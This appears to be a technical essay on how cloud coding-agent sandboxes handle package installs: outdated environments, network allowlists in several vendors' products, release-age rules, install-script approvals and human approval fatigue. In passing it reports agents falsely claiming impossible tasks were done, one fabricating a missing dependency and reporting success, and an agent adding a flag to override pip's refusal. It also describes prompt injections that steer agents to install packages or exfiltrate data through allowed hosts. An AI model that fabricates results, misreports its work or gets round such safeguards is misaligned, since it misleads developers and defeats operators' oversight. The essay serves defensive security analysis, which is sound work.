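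### Environments that go out of date

An environment that never changes doesn't receive security fixes. Many public container images are out of date. *Vulnerability Analysis of 2500 Docker Hub Images* (2020) found that 31.4% of the images it examined on Docker Hub, the main public collection, had gone at least 400 days without an update. *Docker under Siege* (2025), a review, cites research finding that about 70% of images built on top of other images used an outdated base, with a median lag of more than five months.

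Neglect is only part of the reason images go out of date. *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (2018) explains that people keep an old image because it "just works" and an upgrade may break something. An operator who fixed the environment for reproducibility has the same reason not to upgrade it.

These studies cover public images of every kind, so they don't show how old the typical agent's environment is. An old library is also less dangerous in a short-lived sandbox with no network than on a public web server, because outsiders can't connect to the sandbox. A malicious file in the repository could still exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. The more common problem is that code the agent tested against old versions fails in production, where the versions are newer.

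Rebuilding on a schedule, the usual way to keep a fixed environment current, mostly reinstalls the same old packages if their versions are pinned. *Idiomatic and Reproducible Software Builds using Containers for Reliable Computing* (2017) passes on advice to rebuild frequently, but a person or an automated tool also has to update the pins and test the result, and each update carries the risk that a new release is malicious. Cursor keeps the working Build when a new one fails, so agents can keep running, but they may stay on an old environment for months if nobody reads the failure notice.

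### When a package is missing

The first problem users notice is a missing package. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, an agent that can't finish installing a project's packages writes that it will "try running jest anyway" (Jest is a test runner). Another user replies that the installation belongs in the setup script.

That answer works if the operator can tell what the project needs. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), agents prepared environments for research code, and many of those environments looked complete but failed when the code ran. Even a minimal run on a CPU worked for only 51.7% to 58.6% of the repositories where it applied. The missing modules varied widely. *HerAgent* attributes 45.6% of the setup failures it classified to incomplete dependencies. Two researchers labeled the failures and initially agreed on only about 70%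 of them, so the share is approximate.

An operator can catch many of these gaps by running the real program once during setup, as well as checking that the packages install. A test run can't catch the Excel case, because the project didn't need openpyxl until the agent wrote the export. Tuttle recommends removing registry access after setup but concedes that full disconnection makes many workloads impractical. Fixing the environment in advance suits routine work on a familiar project much better than work that keeps adding new software.

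If the environment still lacks something the task needs, the agent has to stop and report it. OpenAI found in early testing that Codex often claimed to have finished tasks that were impossible. It then trained codex-1 in environments with missing files and other faults, and rewarded the model for reporting what was missing. The share of test cases in which the model correctly reported that it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%. However, the cases were synthetic, and the model still failed to report the problem in about one in seven.

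*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tests the problem more directly, using repositories built to require a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The agent could make the tests pass only by inventing a replacement or changing the tests, and the correct response was to report that setup was impossible. One agent, SetupX, sometimes fabricated the dependency and reported success. A developer who saw only the passing tests would have no reason to suspect the fabrication.

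Some of the reporting can come from outside the model. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a firewall that adds a warning to the pull request whenever it blocks a request. The warning doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but it appears only if the agent tried to connect, so an agent that writes a substitute for a missing package without first trying to download it would trigger no warning.

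## Opening the package registries and little else

The agent that couldn't install openpyxl needed only one download from PyPI. Many products therefore block the network by default but allow connections to the hosts that serve packages. Under such a policy, the agent can install openpyxl in the middle of its task. The script in OpenAI's example of a malicious GitHub issue still fails, because the server it posts to isn't one of the allowed hosts.

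If the network is closed except for package registries and a few other hosts, the operator doesn't have to predict every package, and the agent can't contact arbitrary servers. The protection depends on which hosts the exception covers, and in most products it covers much more than registries.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers. A developer defines an environment, which sets the packages and network rules, then starts sessions in it. Each session gets a fresh Linux container.

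The network rules have two modes. In `unrestricted` mode, code in the sandbox can contact any host that isn't on a general safety blocklist. In `limited` mode it can contact nothing until the developer adds exceptions, using these settings:

- `allowed_hosts`, a list of host names that the developer writes
- `allow_package_managers`, a switch that opens a list of hosts kept by Anthropic
- `allow_mcp_servers`, a switch that opens the servers the developer has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models outside tools

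Both switches are off by default. An entry in `allowed_hosts` can't include a path, so a developer can allow all of `github.com` but can't limit access to one repository.

The package switch currently opens 36 hosts in ten groups. Two belong to PyPI, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. Others serve JavaScript, Rust, Go, Java, Ruby and PHP packages, Ubuntu software and container images. The list also includes six GitHub hosts, one GitLab host and one Bitbucket host, presumably because some installs fetch source code or prebuilt files from them. The switch can't be limited to one language, so a developer who only needs Python packages opens all ten groups.

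An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described the switch as giving access to "public package registries (such as PyPI and npm)" and didn't mention code hosts. A developer who relied on that description could easily have missed that the switch also gave access to GitHub.

According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments created through the API have unrestricted network access by default, while those created through Claude Studio, Anthropic's own interface, start in limited mode. A team that tries out an agent in Claude Studio and then rebuilds it through the API will give the agent unrestricted access unless someone sets the mode to limited.

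Pluto Security reports that the network controls worked in its tests, and it calls switching to limited mode the most effective security change a developer can make. The company tested whether the sandbox enforces its list of allowed hosts, but not whether access to those hosts is safe.

### Three configurations

All three configurations below use limited mode.

| What the developer sets | Hosts the sandbox can reach | Can the developer preinstall through the `packages` field? |
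|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | None | No |
| `allowed_hosts` with PyPI's two hosts, package switch off | PyPI's two hosts | No |
| `allowed_hosts` with `api.example.com`, package switch on | `api.example.com` and Anthropic's 36 package and code hosts | Yes |

The first configuration is less restrictive than it looks. The agent can still use files, memory stores and GitHub repositories that the developer attaches to the session. The container also comes with several programming languages, two database servers, LibreOffice and common Python libraries, including pandas and openpyxl. The agent could write and test the Excel export there without network access.

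The second configuration comes closest to opening the package registries and little else. The agent can use pip during the session, but npm fails and the agent can't reach GitHub. Python packages also fail to install if their build downloads something from another site.

In limited mode, `allowed_hosts` also governs the model's web search and page-fetching tools, which run on Anthropic's servers rather than in the sandbox. Listing `pypi.org` by hand therefore lets the agent read project pages there through those tools, and whoever publishes a package writes its page. The package switch doesn't add hosts for the web tools, so in the third configuration they can open pages only on `api.example.com`. A program in the sandbox can still fetch a page from any of the 36 hosts.

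Anthropic gives the third configuration as its example for an agent that installs packages.

### Preinstalling leaves the registries open

Developers can use the `packages` field to have software installed before the agent uses the sandbox, such as `scikit-learn` under pip or `express` under npm. Anthropic leaves it to the developer to check that each package exists, and installs the latest version if the developer doesn't specify a version.

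In limited mode, the API rejects a request with a 400 error if the developer fills in `packages` but leaves the package switch off, even if `allowed_hosts` lists the registry hosts. Anthropic doesn't explain why listing the hosts isn't enough. This rules out the obvious way to request a fixed environment, with everything installed in advance and the agent cut off from the registries.

The developer therefore has to turn the switch on. But it applies to the whole session, so all 36 hosts stay reachable while the agent works, even if the developer meant to fix the environment's contents in advance. The agent may never need the registries, but an attacker who gets a prompt injection past the model can still have it install a package or contact a code host.

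Codex cloud avoids this by giving setup its own network access, which ends before the agent starts. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on repositories in the background, also separates setup from the agent's work. Its firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, so a team's setup steps can download packages freely. The team can then turn off the firewall's list of allowed package hosts, and the agent works with what setup installed. GitHub lists this exemption among the firewall's limitations, and it is a real one, because a program that starts during setup and keeps running is also outside the firewall.

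Claude Code's cloud sessions have the same coupling. The operator can close the network by hand after a session starts, but this only partly solves the problem. Anthropic applies the change within about a minute, but the next session runs the setup script again, and its installs fail unless the operator has reopened the network.

Developers using Managed Agents have a few other ways to preinstall packages. The simplest is to rely on the software already in the container, which may be enough for data analysis and office documents. They can also attach package files to the session for pip to install, but must include every transitive dependency, in a build compatible with the container's version of Linux. Committing the dependencies to the repository works similarly but makes the repository larger. Anthropic also lets developers run the sandbox on their own infrastructure, where they control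 the installed software and the network. This gives the cleanest separation, but they then have to do much of the work the service was supposed to take over.

### What other products open

The same compromise appears in other products with different defaults and much longer lists.

| Product | Network access in a new environment | What the package setting opens | Finer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, through the API | Open, apart from a blocklist | 36 hosts, eight of them code hosts | None by path or type of request in `allowed_hosts` |
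| Claude Code, cloud sessions | Package list open | About 200 entries, including cloud platforms | A proxy for GitHub traffic |
| Codex cloud | Off | 71 domains | Optional limit to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
| Copilot cloud agent | Package list open | Language registries, system software, container images, certificates and browser downloads | Custom rules can name a path |

The default access level in Claude Code used to be called Trusted. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes Trusted as allowing package registries, GitHub and cloud development kits, and lists three other levels, None, Full and Custom. New environments now start at Limited with "Allow package managers" checked, and environments saved as Trusted can still reach the same hosts.

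The label on that box is misleading. The older documentation gives the full list of about 200 entries, which includes Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, several monitoring services and a font library. One entry, `*.amazonaws.com`, covers every Amazon cloud address under that name, including storage that belongs to Amazon's customers. "Allow package managers" therefore permits far more in Claude Code than the setting of almost the same name does in Managed Agents.

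In Codex cloud, an operator who turns on internet access chooses among an empty list of allowed domains, a preset called "Common dependencies" and the unrestricted internet. OpenAI offers the preset because finding the right domains can take trial and error. The preset's 71 domains include the main registries and code hosts, but also `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `azure.com`, which offer much besides packages. The operator can add more domains. Limiting request types is a separate option, so choosing "Common dependencies" doesn't by itself restrict the agent to reading.

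Copilot's firewall and its recommended list are both on by default, and some hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub stay open whatever the team chooses. Until April 2026, teams configured these settings one repository at a time. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced organization-wide controls, including a setting that stops repository administrators from adding their own hosts. GitHub still allows those additions by default, and an organization's list doesn't limit much if each repository can extend it.

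Claude's chat product offers a similar setting to people who may never have used a package manager. Claude can run code there to make spreadsheets, slides and documents. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owner can turn network access off, allow package managers only, add named domains, or allow all domains except those on a blocklist. Package access is on by default on personal plans and off by default on Enterprise plans. For Team plans, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists the default as off in one place and package managers only in another, so an owner has to check the actual setting.

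Anthropic advises cautious organizations to start with the network off, then allow package managers, and add other domains only as they need them. Allowing package managers may be a larger first step than an owner expects, because the approved sources include npm, PyPI and GitHub.

### Does the list keep data in?

Opening a host for downloads can also permit uploads, as the earlier npm example showed. Host-level control, such as a list of allowed hosts, limits only which computers a program may contact. Operation-level control also checks each request, such as whether it reads or writes, which part of the site it concerns and whose account it uses.

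The difference matters most for code hosts, because people upload code to them as well as download it. GitHub accepts both at the same address, so a rule based only on the address can't permit one without the other. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a user's notes on the service, cites Anthropic's documentation as warning that the package switch gives access per host, not per operation, and that an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could send files out through an allowed code host. The attribution is second-hand, but readers can reach the same conclusion from the published list of hosts.

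Anthropic ran into the general problem in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. An outside researcher showed that, even with the sandbox working as designed, data could leave through a host that the allowlist had to permit for the product to work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but that it "may be better conceptualized as a capability grant". On that view, the operator should ask of each entry what someone with an account on that host could do there. Most people would give quite different answers for `files.pythonhosted.org` and `*.amazonaws.com`.

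The vendors acknowledge that their lists have limits. GitHub says its firewall isn't a comprehensive security solution and warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. OpenAI recommends allowing only the domains and request types that the task needs, and reviewing the agent's output and work log. Anthropic tells users of the file-creation feature that Claude could be tricked into sending information from the conversation or from connected services to outsiders. It also warns developers that the model's behavior "is not a security control", because an agent may try another approach after a site blocks it.

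Anthropic makes one claim that is too strong, that turning off network access in the file-creation feature eliminates the risk of data leaving the sandbox. Further down, it notes that MCP integrations can still communicate regardless of the network setting. An owner who wants full protection has to check those connections as well.

Even an imperfect list of allowed hosts prevents many attacks. An attack that sends data to the attacker's own server fails, as does a malicious package that contacts an unlisted host for further instructions. The agent also can't visit arbitrary websites and pick up instructions there. These restrictions hinder the agent very little on most programming tasks.

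Default lists are weakest against an attacker who has prepared for them, because vendors publish the lists and anyone can see in advance which hosts will be open. That may not matter if the sandbox holds an open-source project. But if it holds customer records, the default list in Claude Code or Codex is a poor barrier, and the operator needs either a closed network or limits on what the agent can do at each open host.

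### Limits on the type of request

Limiting Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests is a simple form of operation-level control, since uploads normally use POST or PUT. If Codex followed instructions in a malicious issue to post a commit to a site that the preset allows, the host list would let the request through but the method limit would block it.

NVIDIA applies the same idea more selectively in its network presets for agents. Under the Balanced preset, only programs listed in the preset can reach `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves files from GitHub repositories, and they can send only GET and HEAD requests. The Open preset does not restrict access to that host.

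Method limits can also block legitimate work. Git usually sends a POST request when it downloads a repository over the web, so a strict limit can stop an agent from fetching a dependency that way. npm sends a POST request to check the registry for known vulnerabilities in newly installed packages, so the limit may disable a security check. Method limits make theft harder but still possible, because even a read request sends the server some information, at least the address requested.

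Filtering requests by method or path also creates technical problems. Most registries use HTTPS, so a firewall between the sandbox and the internet can normally detect which host a program is contacting but not the method or path. To filter by those, it has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers agents that run inside automated repository workflows, describes this as an option. GitHub warns that the firewall then acts as a "man-in-the-middle" and advises developers to turn the feature on only when they need to filter by address within a site. The inspecting firewall can read everything that passes through it, including passwords, so the operator must protect it too. Even an ordinary proxy can break an install. Anthropic has found that Bun, a JavaScript tool, doesn't fetch packages reliably through the proxy for Claude Code's cloud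 sessions.

### Keeping write credentials away from the agent

Another reply is that an agent can't upload anything unless it has an account with write permission. If the sandbox holds no credentials for such an account, an open code host is less dangerous.

Claude Code's cloud sessions follow this principle for GitHub. A proxy keeps the operator's token outside the virtual machine, as Docker's does, and limits GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session. It also blocks requests for the source archive of any other repository, even a public one. This is much tighter than a host-level rule, but a dependency that comes as an archive from an unattached GitHub repository won't download.

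The operator can also store other keys outside the machine for the proxy to add to requests. Anthropic never attaches these keys to requests for several public registries, including PyPI and npm, so the agent can't use them to publish packages there. But adding a key also lets sessions reach the key's host, even if the environment's network level would otherwise block it.

Copilot has comparable limits that protect the main code from bad changes. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and automated workflows don't run on its changes until a person with write access approves them.

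Claude Code's rules on pushing, by contrast, have loosened. In the older documentation, the agent could push only to the branch it was working on. Under the current rules, the proxy rejects deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but it doesn't limit which branches the agent can update. Anthropic advises teams to set that limit on GitHub. A team that relied on the old rule and hasn't protected its main branch now has less protection than it may think.

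All of these measures concern the operator's own credentials. They don't address an attacker who supplies an account, as discussed earlier for publishing to npm. Anthropic dealt with this problem in Cowork by adding a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's own service only if they carry the session's own token. An operator could build the same check for a private registry. Claude Code's default settings don't appear to include an equivalent for GitLab, Bitbucket or the public clouds, because the special proxy covers only GitHub.

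### Shorter lists, and who maintains them

The most direct way to fix an overlong list of allowed hosts is to shorten it. GitHub's workflow product groups package hosts by language, so a developer can allow `python` without `node`. The developer can also block a group, which overrides any rule that allows it. If the developer sets no network rules, the agent can reach only basic infrastructure, such as certificate services and Ubuntu packages. A developer can therefore limit a Python project to roughly the package registries and little else without knowing the names of PyPI's hosts.

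Copilot's custom rules can be narrower still. A team can allow `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` without opening other projects on the same server. GitHub's own recommended list does this once, for an upload host where it allows only the chat attachments folder. The list also includes a specific Amazon storage address, `github-cloud.s3.amazonaws.com`, whereas Anthropic's list for Claude Code has a wildcard for all of `amazonaws.com`. Both let an agent download files stored in Amazon's cloud, but GitHub's entry doesn't open every other customer's storage.

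Some products limit how far users can shorten the list of allowed hosts. In Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, code that Claude runs can reach a built-in list of hosts grouped by purpose. Users can turn off any group except package management.

Shorter lists take work to maintain. Registries move their files to new hosts, so installs may later fail with a list that was once complete. GitHub's workflow product warns developers who write `pypi.org` by hand and recommends the `python` group instead, because GitHub maintains that group. OpenAI promises to keep the "Common dependencies" preset up to date, and Anthropic says it maintains the list behind the Managed Agents switch and can change it.

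This is convenient, but the operator has approved a list whose contents can change later. Claude Code's list has already gained `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, the addresses of Cloudflare's storage service. There may be a good reason for the addition, such as a registry that keeps its files there, but anyone who checked the old list and left the box ticked now allows access to another service where outsiders can rent storage. Anthropic also doesn't keep versions of a Managed Agents environment and advises developers to record changes themselves. To establish later what a particular session could reach, they would also need to save copies of Anthropic's host list.

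Google's *Gemini Environments API* leaves more of the work to the developer, who writes a rule for each domain and can have Google add a credential to matching requests. This list doesn't grow when the vendor changes a preset, but it no longer restricts access if the developer responds to a failed install by adding `*`, which opens every domain.

An operator that wants a short, stable list of allowed hosts can run a package mirror and allow only that host. The mirror can allow downloads and refuse uploads from the agent, so the operator can control individual operations without a firewall that decrypts everyone's traffic. The operator also decides when the mirror's address changes. In Managed Agents, the developer would add the mirror to `allowed_hosts`, leave the package switch off and point pip to the mirror, provided that it accepts connections from Anthropic's sandboxes. Claude Science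 supports mirrors directly. It requires an encrypted connection for any mirror set through the settings page, and it rejects addresses that contain a password.

GitHub gives an internal package registry as an example of what an organization might add to Copilot's allowlist. The organization's entries are added to the recommended list, so the agent can still use the public registries on that list unless an administrator turns the list off.

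## Letting the agent ask and something else decide

A mirror moves the choice of packages from the agent to whoever fills the mirror. In the fourth position, the agent may propose any package, and a fixed rule, a second model or a person decides whether to allow each install. In the Excel example, the agent would ask for openpyxl, say why it needs it, and then wait or work on something else.

In a design described by Novita AI, which sells sandboxes for agents, the agent submits a list of packages, and a program compares each with an allowlist and the project's lockfile. Packages that match can be installed, and the rest go into a queue with their name, version and purpose for a person to review. Novita says the check should run where the package manager runs, outside the model's reasoning, so that the agent can't get around it by rewording the command.

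### Is it the right package?

A package's existence in a registry is weak evidence that it's the one the agent meant, because attackers register likely mistakes, such as `requets` for `requests`. An agent that responds to a failed install by trying similar names could easily install one of these.

Neither people nor agents reliably notice a misspelled package name, so it helps to compare the name with a list that someone has already reviewed. Novita's claim that an agent, unlike a person, won't notice the wrong spelling seems too strong. Attackers registered misspelled names long before agents existed because people install them, and a capable model usually knows how to spell a popular library.

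If a package isn't on the list, the reviewer should know where the agent found its name. An import error from the project's own code is much better evidence than a comment in a GitHub issue. Novita's request form has no field for this, and an operator should add one.

### How old is the release?

A minimum release age makes the package manager ignore versions newer than a set age. pnpm, an alternative to npm, introduced the setting in September 2025. Kochan explains in *pnpm 10.16* that attackers had compromised several popular packages, and that registries usually remove such releases within an hour. InfoQ (2026) reported that pnpm 11 would apply a one-day minimum by default. npm added a similar setting in February 2026, and uv, Astral's package manager for Python, also has one.

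| Package manager | Setting | Unit | Default | If no old enough version fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | Minutes | 1440, or 24 hours | Installs a newer one, unless strict mode is on |
| npm | `min-release-age` | Days | Off | Stops with an error |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | A duration such as "24 hours", or a date | Off | Fails to find a solution |

It's easy to make mistakes when copying values between the two tools, because pnpm counts in minutes and npm in days. Someone who copies pnpm's 1440 into npm's setting will refuse everything published in the past four years or so, and will notice quickly. A seven-day rule copied from npm into pnpm becomes a seven-minute rule, which the user may never notice.

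pnpm's default is also weaker than it looks. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, strict mode is off unless the user sets the minimum age explicitly. If a project asks for version 4.2.1 or later and 4.2.1 came out twenty minutes ago, pnpm installs it. NewReleases' *pnpm 11.1.3*, a copy of pnpm's release notes, adds that pnpm then writes the new version into the project's list of exceptions and mentions it in a single message. A malicious issue that tells an agent to upgrade to 4.2.1 would therefore succeed under the default. The operator can prevent this by writing `minimumReleaseAge: 1440` in the configuration, which leaves the number unchanged but turns strict mode on.

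An agent that can choose its own command-line options can turn off most of these rules. According to npm's *Config*, command-line options override every configuration file, and in uv, `--exclude-newer false` removes the cutoff. Operators should expect agents to try this, since the agent in the httpx example added an override flag as soon as pip refused.

The error messages may encourage it. When npm's rule blocks a version, the message gives the cutoff date but adds that in most cases the user has requested a version that doesn't exist, as the example in JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* shows. uv leaves the cutoff out of its message and treats newer files as if nobody had published them. Astral does this for reproducibility, but an agent can't tell from the message that waiting a day would solve the problem.

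Some mirrors don't pass on publication dates. When a date is missing, pnpm by default skips the age check for that package, while uv treats the file as unavailable. An operator who uses such a mirror for both could end up with no age check for JavaScript packages and no Python installs at all.

### What a day's delay buys

Suppose an attacker publishes version 4.2.1 of a popular library at 09:00 on Monday, and the registry removes it at 10:00. An operator runs 240 agent sessions a day, evenly spread, and each installs the newest version the package manager allows. Without a minimum age for releases, about ten sessions install the malicious version. With an enforced 24-hour minimum, none do, because 4.2.1 would only become eligible at 09:00 on Tuesday, 23 hours after its removal. Those ten sessions install 4.2.0 instead and probably work just as well.

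Now suppose 4.2.1 is genuine and fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The same rule gives all 240 sessions the vulnerable version until Tuesday morning. A seven-day rule, the minimum that Pareto Security's *Package managers delay new releases (Windows)* recommends, raises the number of sessions to 1,680. The flaw may pose little danger to a short-lived sandbox. The greater risk is that an agent writes 4.2.0 into a public website's lockfile, and the site then runs that version for much longer than a day.

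Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes how a 24-hour minimum release age delayed an urgent fix until the team added an exception. npm has a similar problem with `npm audit fix`, its command for replacing vulnerable packages. If the fix is too new, npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error code.

In pnpm, an exception can be limited to an exact version, such as `nx@21.6.5`. npm's exceptions go by package name or pattern, so an exception made for one release also allows later ones until someone removes it. An attacker can exploit the exception process by writing an issue that calls a malicious release an urgent security fix. Whoever grants the exception should look for an advisory from the library's maintainers rather than rely on the agent's account of the issue.

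Some packages release so often that the minimum-release-age rule routinely causes problems. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* traces failed automated builds to `caniuse-lite`, a list of browser features that gets a new version almost every day. Developers usually get it as a dependency of another package rather than choosing it themselves.

### What delay can't catch

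The rule works only if somebody discovers the attack during the wait. A backdoor that stays hidden for five weeks gets past both a 24-hour rule and a seven-day rule. An attacker can deliberately delay discovery, for example by writing code that does nothing until a certain date. A misspelled package that has been on the registry for a month also passes, because the rule is based only on the release's age, not on who published it or why.

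Astral describes the delay as time for the community to vet a new version. It is reasonable to worry that if everyone waited, nobody would be using the version during that time, but security companies can still scan a release as soon as it appears, without installing it in anyone's project. pnpm estimates that most malicious releases disappear within an hour, but gives no data, so the estimate is harder to assess. mcollina's developer guide, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, says hours. A 24-hour rule would work under either estimate, though the margin would be smaller if removal takes hours.

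pnpm has another check that doesn't depend on anyone finding the attack. With `trustPolicy` set to `no-downgrade`, it refuses a release that carries weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one did. If a project has always published through a verified automated process and a new version arrives without that verification, someone may have stolen a maintainer's password. The check is off by default. It also fails against an attacker who controls the verified process itself, as happened in some of the npm attacks that Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, discusses.

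### Is it on the approved list, and is it the same file?

An approved list can name packages, versions or exact files, and these give very different protection. Novita's sample list allows numpy up to "2.x", which includes versions that don't exist yet, so the operator has approved whatever numpy's maintainers, or anyone who takes over their account, publish in that range. The list also has to cover transitive dependencies.

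A curated mirror enforces the list. The operator copies reviewed packages to the mirror and blocks the public registries, so the agent can't install anything else, however it phrases the command. Novita points out that a malicious package can still get through the review and onto the mirror. Its sample pip configuration also includes a `trusted-host` line worth deleting, because that setting makes pip accept the mirror even without a valid certificate, which weakens the connection the arrangement depends on.

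A mirror can also apply an age rule, which the agent can't turn off with a command-line option. ProGet, a mirror made by the software company Inedo, offers this. On Inedo's forum, a user with a seven-day rule reported that ProGet had blocked the latest version of an npm package, although the release was seven and a half days old by the user's count. The user got around this by setting npm's own minimum to eight days, so that npm chose a version the mirror would accept. An install fails when the mirror refuses a file, but a package manager with its own age rule picks an older version instead. Using both, with the longer delay in the package manager, gives the agent fewer errors to work around.

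The next check is hash checking, which `npm ci` and pip's `--require-hashes` option enforce. A matching hash shows that the file is the one somebody recorded earlier, so the check is only as reliable as the decision to record that file. A package the project has never used has no recorded hash, so the approval step has to create one, preferably for the exact file the reviewer looked at.

An agent that adds a dependency normally updates the lockfile too, so comparing the install with the agent's own copy proves very little. The operator can compare it with the lockfile on the main branch instead. pnpm addresses part of this problem by checking lockfile entries against the age rule before it downloads anything, in case someone created the file under a weaker rule. Projects can skip this check, but pnpm advises against doing so where outside collaborators can edit the lockfile. The same caution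 should apply to an agent that reads issues written by strangers.

### May its install scripts run?

npm 12 skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. According to Gooding, who writes for the package-security company Socket, almost every worm and password stealer that hit npm since late 2025 ran during installation. Some of them contained no visible script. In the attacks known as "Phantom Gyp", the package included a small `binding.gyp` file, which made npm start a build and run the attacker's code. npm 12 blocks these builds as well.

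By default, npm skips a blocked install script, prints a warning and reports that the install succeeded. If the script was supposed to compile part of the package, the program fails later, when it tries to load the missing part. Packages that need approval include the image library sharp and the browser-testing tools Playwright and Puppeteer, all common in web projects. An agent could spend a long time looking for a bug in its own code before it connects the failure to the earlier warning. Setting `strict-allow-scripts` makes the install fail immediately, which is easier for an agent to understand and report.

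Approvals in npm apply to one version by default, so a new release needs a new approval. npm's list of pending scripts shows the command each would run but not what the command does, such as whether it contacts a server or reads environment variables. A reviewer who approves a script is therefore mostly trusting the package's name. One contributor has proposed a report that would show what each script does and whether it has changed since the last approval.

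pnpm has blocked dependency scripts since version 10 and keeps its approvals in `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, which is a project file like npm's. It also has a broader `ignoreScripts` setting, but pnpm's *Build Settings* warns that this doesn't stop `.pnpmfile.mjs`, a file of custom code that a project can contain. npm's `ignore-scripts` does disable npm's equivalent. An operator who moves a project from one to the other shouldn't assume that similar names mean the same thing.

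### Which programs may connect?

All these checks are designed for software that arrives through a package manager, so most of them never run if the agent downloads an archive with curl and unpacks it. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, addresses this by listing which programs may contact each allowed host. In the example from NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (2026), only pip and uv may contact PyPI's two hosts, so curl and the agent's own program can't. The operator can replace PyPI with an internal registry in the same rule.

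The limit is less strict in practice than in the example. pip is a Python program, and the default policy for one of the agents NVIDIA supports lets Python itself reach PyPI. Any script run with that copy of Python, including one from a malicious package, can then contact PyPI too. The policy still limits these scripts to GET requests, so they can't publish anything there. The limit on requests matters even more for npm, because the same program installs and publishes packages.

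NVIDIA also offers NemoClaw, software for running agents inside OpenShell. If the agent tries to contact a host that isn't on the allowlist, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows a human operator the host, the port and the program that made the request. The operator approves or denies the request, and the agent can reach an approved host for the rest of the session.

Here the operator approves hosts, which does little to control packages. The default "Balanced" setting already allows access to npm and PyPI, so an agent can install any package from either without the operator's approval. When the operator is asked, the request shows which server the agent wants to reach, but not which package it wants or why. The "Personal" setting allows access to the whole web on the usual ports without asking.

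### Approving commands

Other products request approval for specific commands. TanStack's *Policy*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how the operator sorts commands into "allow", "ask" and "deny". Its example puts `pnpm test` under "allow", `pnpm install` under "ask" and anything that starts with `sudo` under "deny". When the agent reaches a command under "ask", it pauses until someone answers.

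Patterns like these are easy to get wrong. In TanStack's system, `pnpm install` without an asterisk matches only that exact command, so it doesn't match `pnpm add` followed by a package name. The agent in the example still has to ask before running `pnpm add`, because the policy requires it to ask about any unlisted command and, separately, about network access. If the operator changed both of those settings to "allow", the agent could add new packages without asking, despite the rule about installs.

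The harness also has to support the rule. TanStack translates its policy into the permission systems of Claude Code, Codex and others, and warns when it skips a rule the system can't express. If the operator only lists commands to deny and allows the rest, Codex doesn't enforce the list, and TanStack relies on the sandbox instead. TanStack recommends Claude Code to anyone who needs to deny individual commands.

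### Do people read the questions?

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people stopped paying close attention, and calls this approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

That figure alone doesn't show that people approve commands without reading them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic says, so someone who read each one carefully might also approve 97%.

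A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software company's site citing Anthropic's announcement, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and didn't get worse as the session went on.

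Anthropic has therefore made this kind of review, which it calls auto mode, the default on most of its subscription plans. Enterprise and API customers still have to turn it on. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since a product that interrupts less is more attractive. The figures also cover dangerous commands in general, not package installs, and the classifier let 116 of those commands through. But the gap between 14% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better than a tired person in a much less favourable test.

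A classifier can detect that a request to install a package came from a stranger's issue and has nothing to do with what the user asked for. But if someone added malicious code to a well-known library this morning, the classifier probably can't tell, because the install command looks the same as it did yesterday. An age rule blocks that release because it is new. Model review is therefore most useful for judging whether the agent needs the package at all, and is a poor replacement for the rules on age, hashes and scripts.

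People seem to review an agent's requests more carefully when asked about a whole plan than about a single command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, so the comparison can't settle whether people review them more carefully, though it does show that people still reject some of what the agent proposes.

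### Interruptions and unattended work

Every question an agent asks a person takes time, and much more if the person is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that a user who has to approve each step can't start a large task and walk away. If an agent asks about a package at 2 a.m. and its operator looks at 9 a.m., one missing library delays the work by seven hours. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose to turn it on, though, and may already have been heavier users.

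Operators can reduce the number of questions a person has to answer by using rules to decide most requests. Suppose a task needs 40 packages, of which 38 match the lockfile, one is on the approved list and one is new. If the harness asks about each package, the person gets 40 questions and may be approving almost everything by the end. Checking the lockfile and the list first leaves only the question about the new package, which the person has a reason to read.

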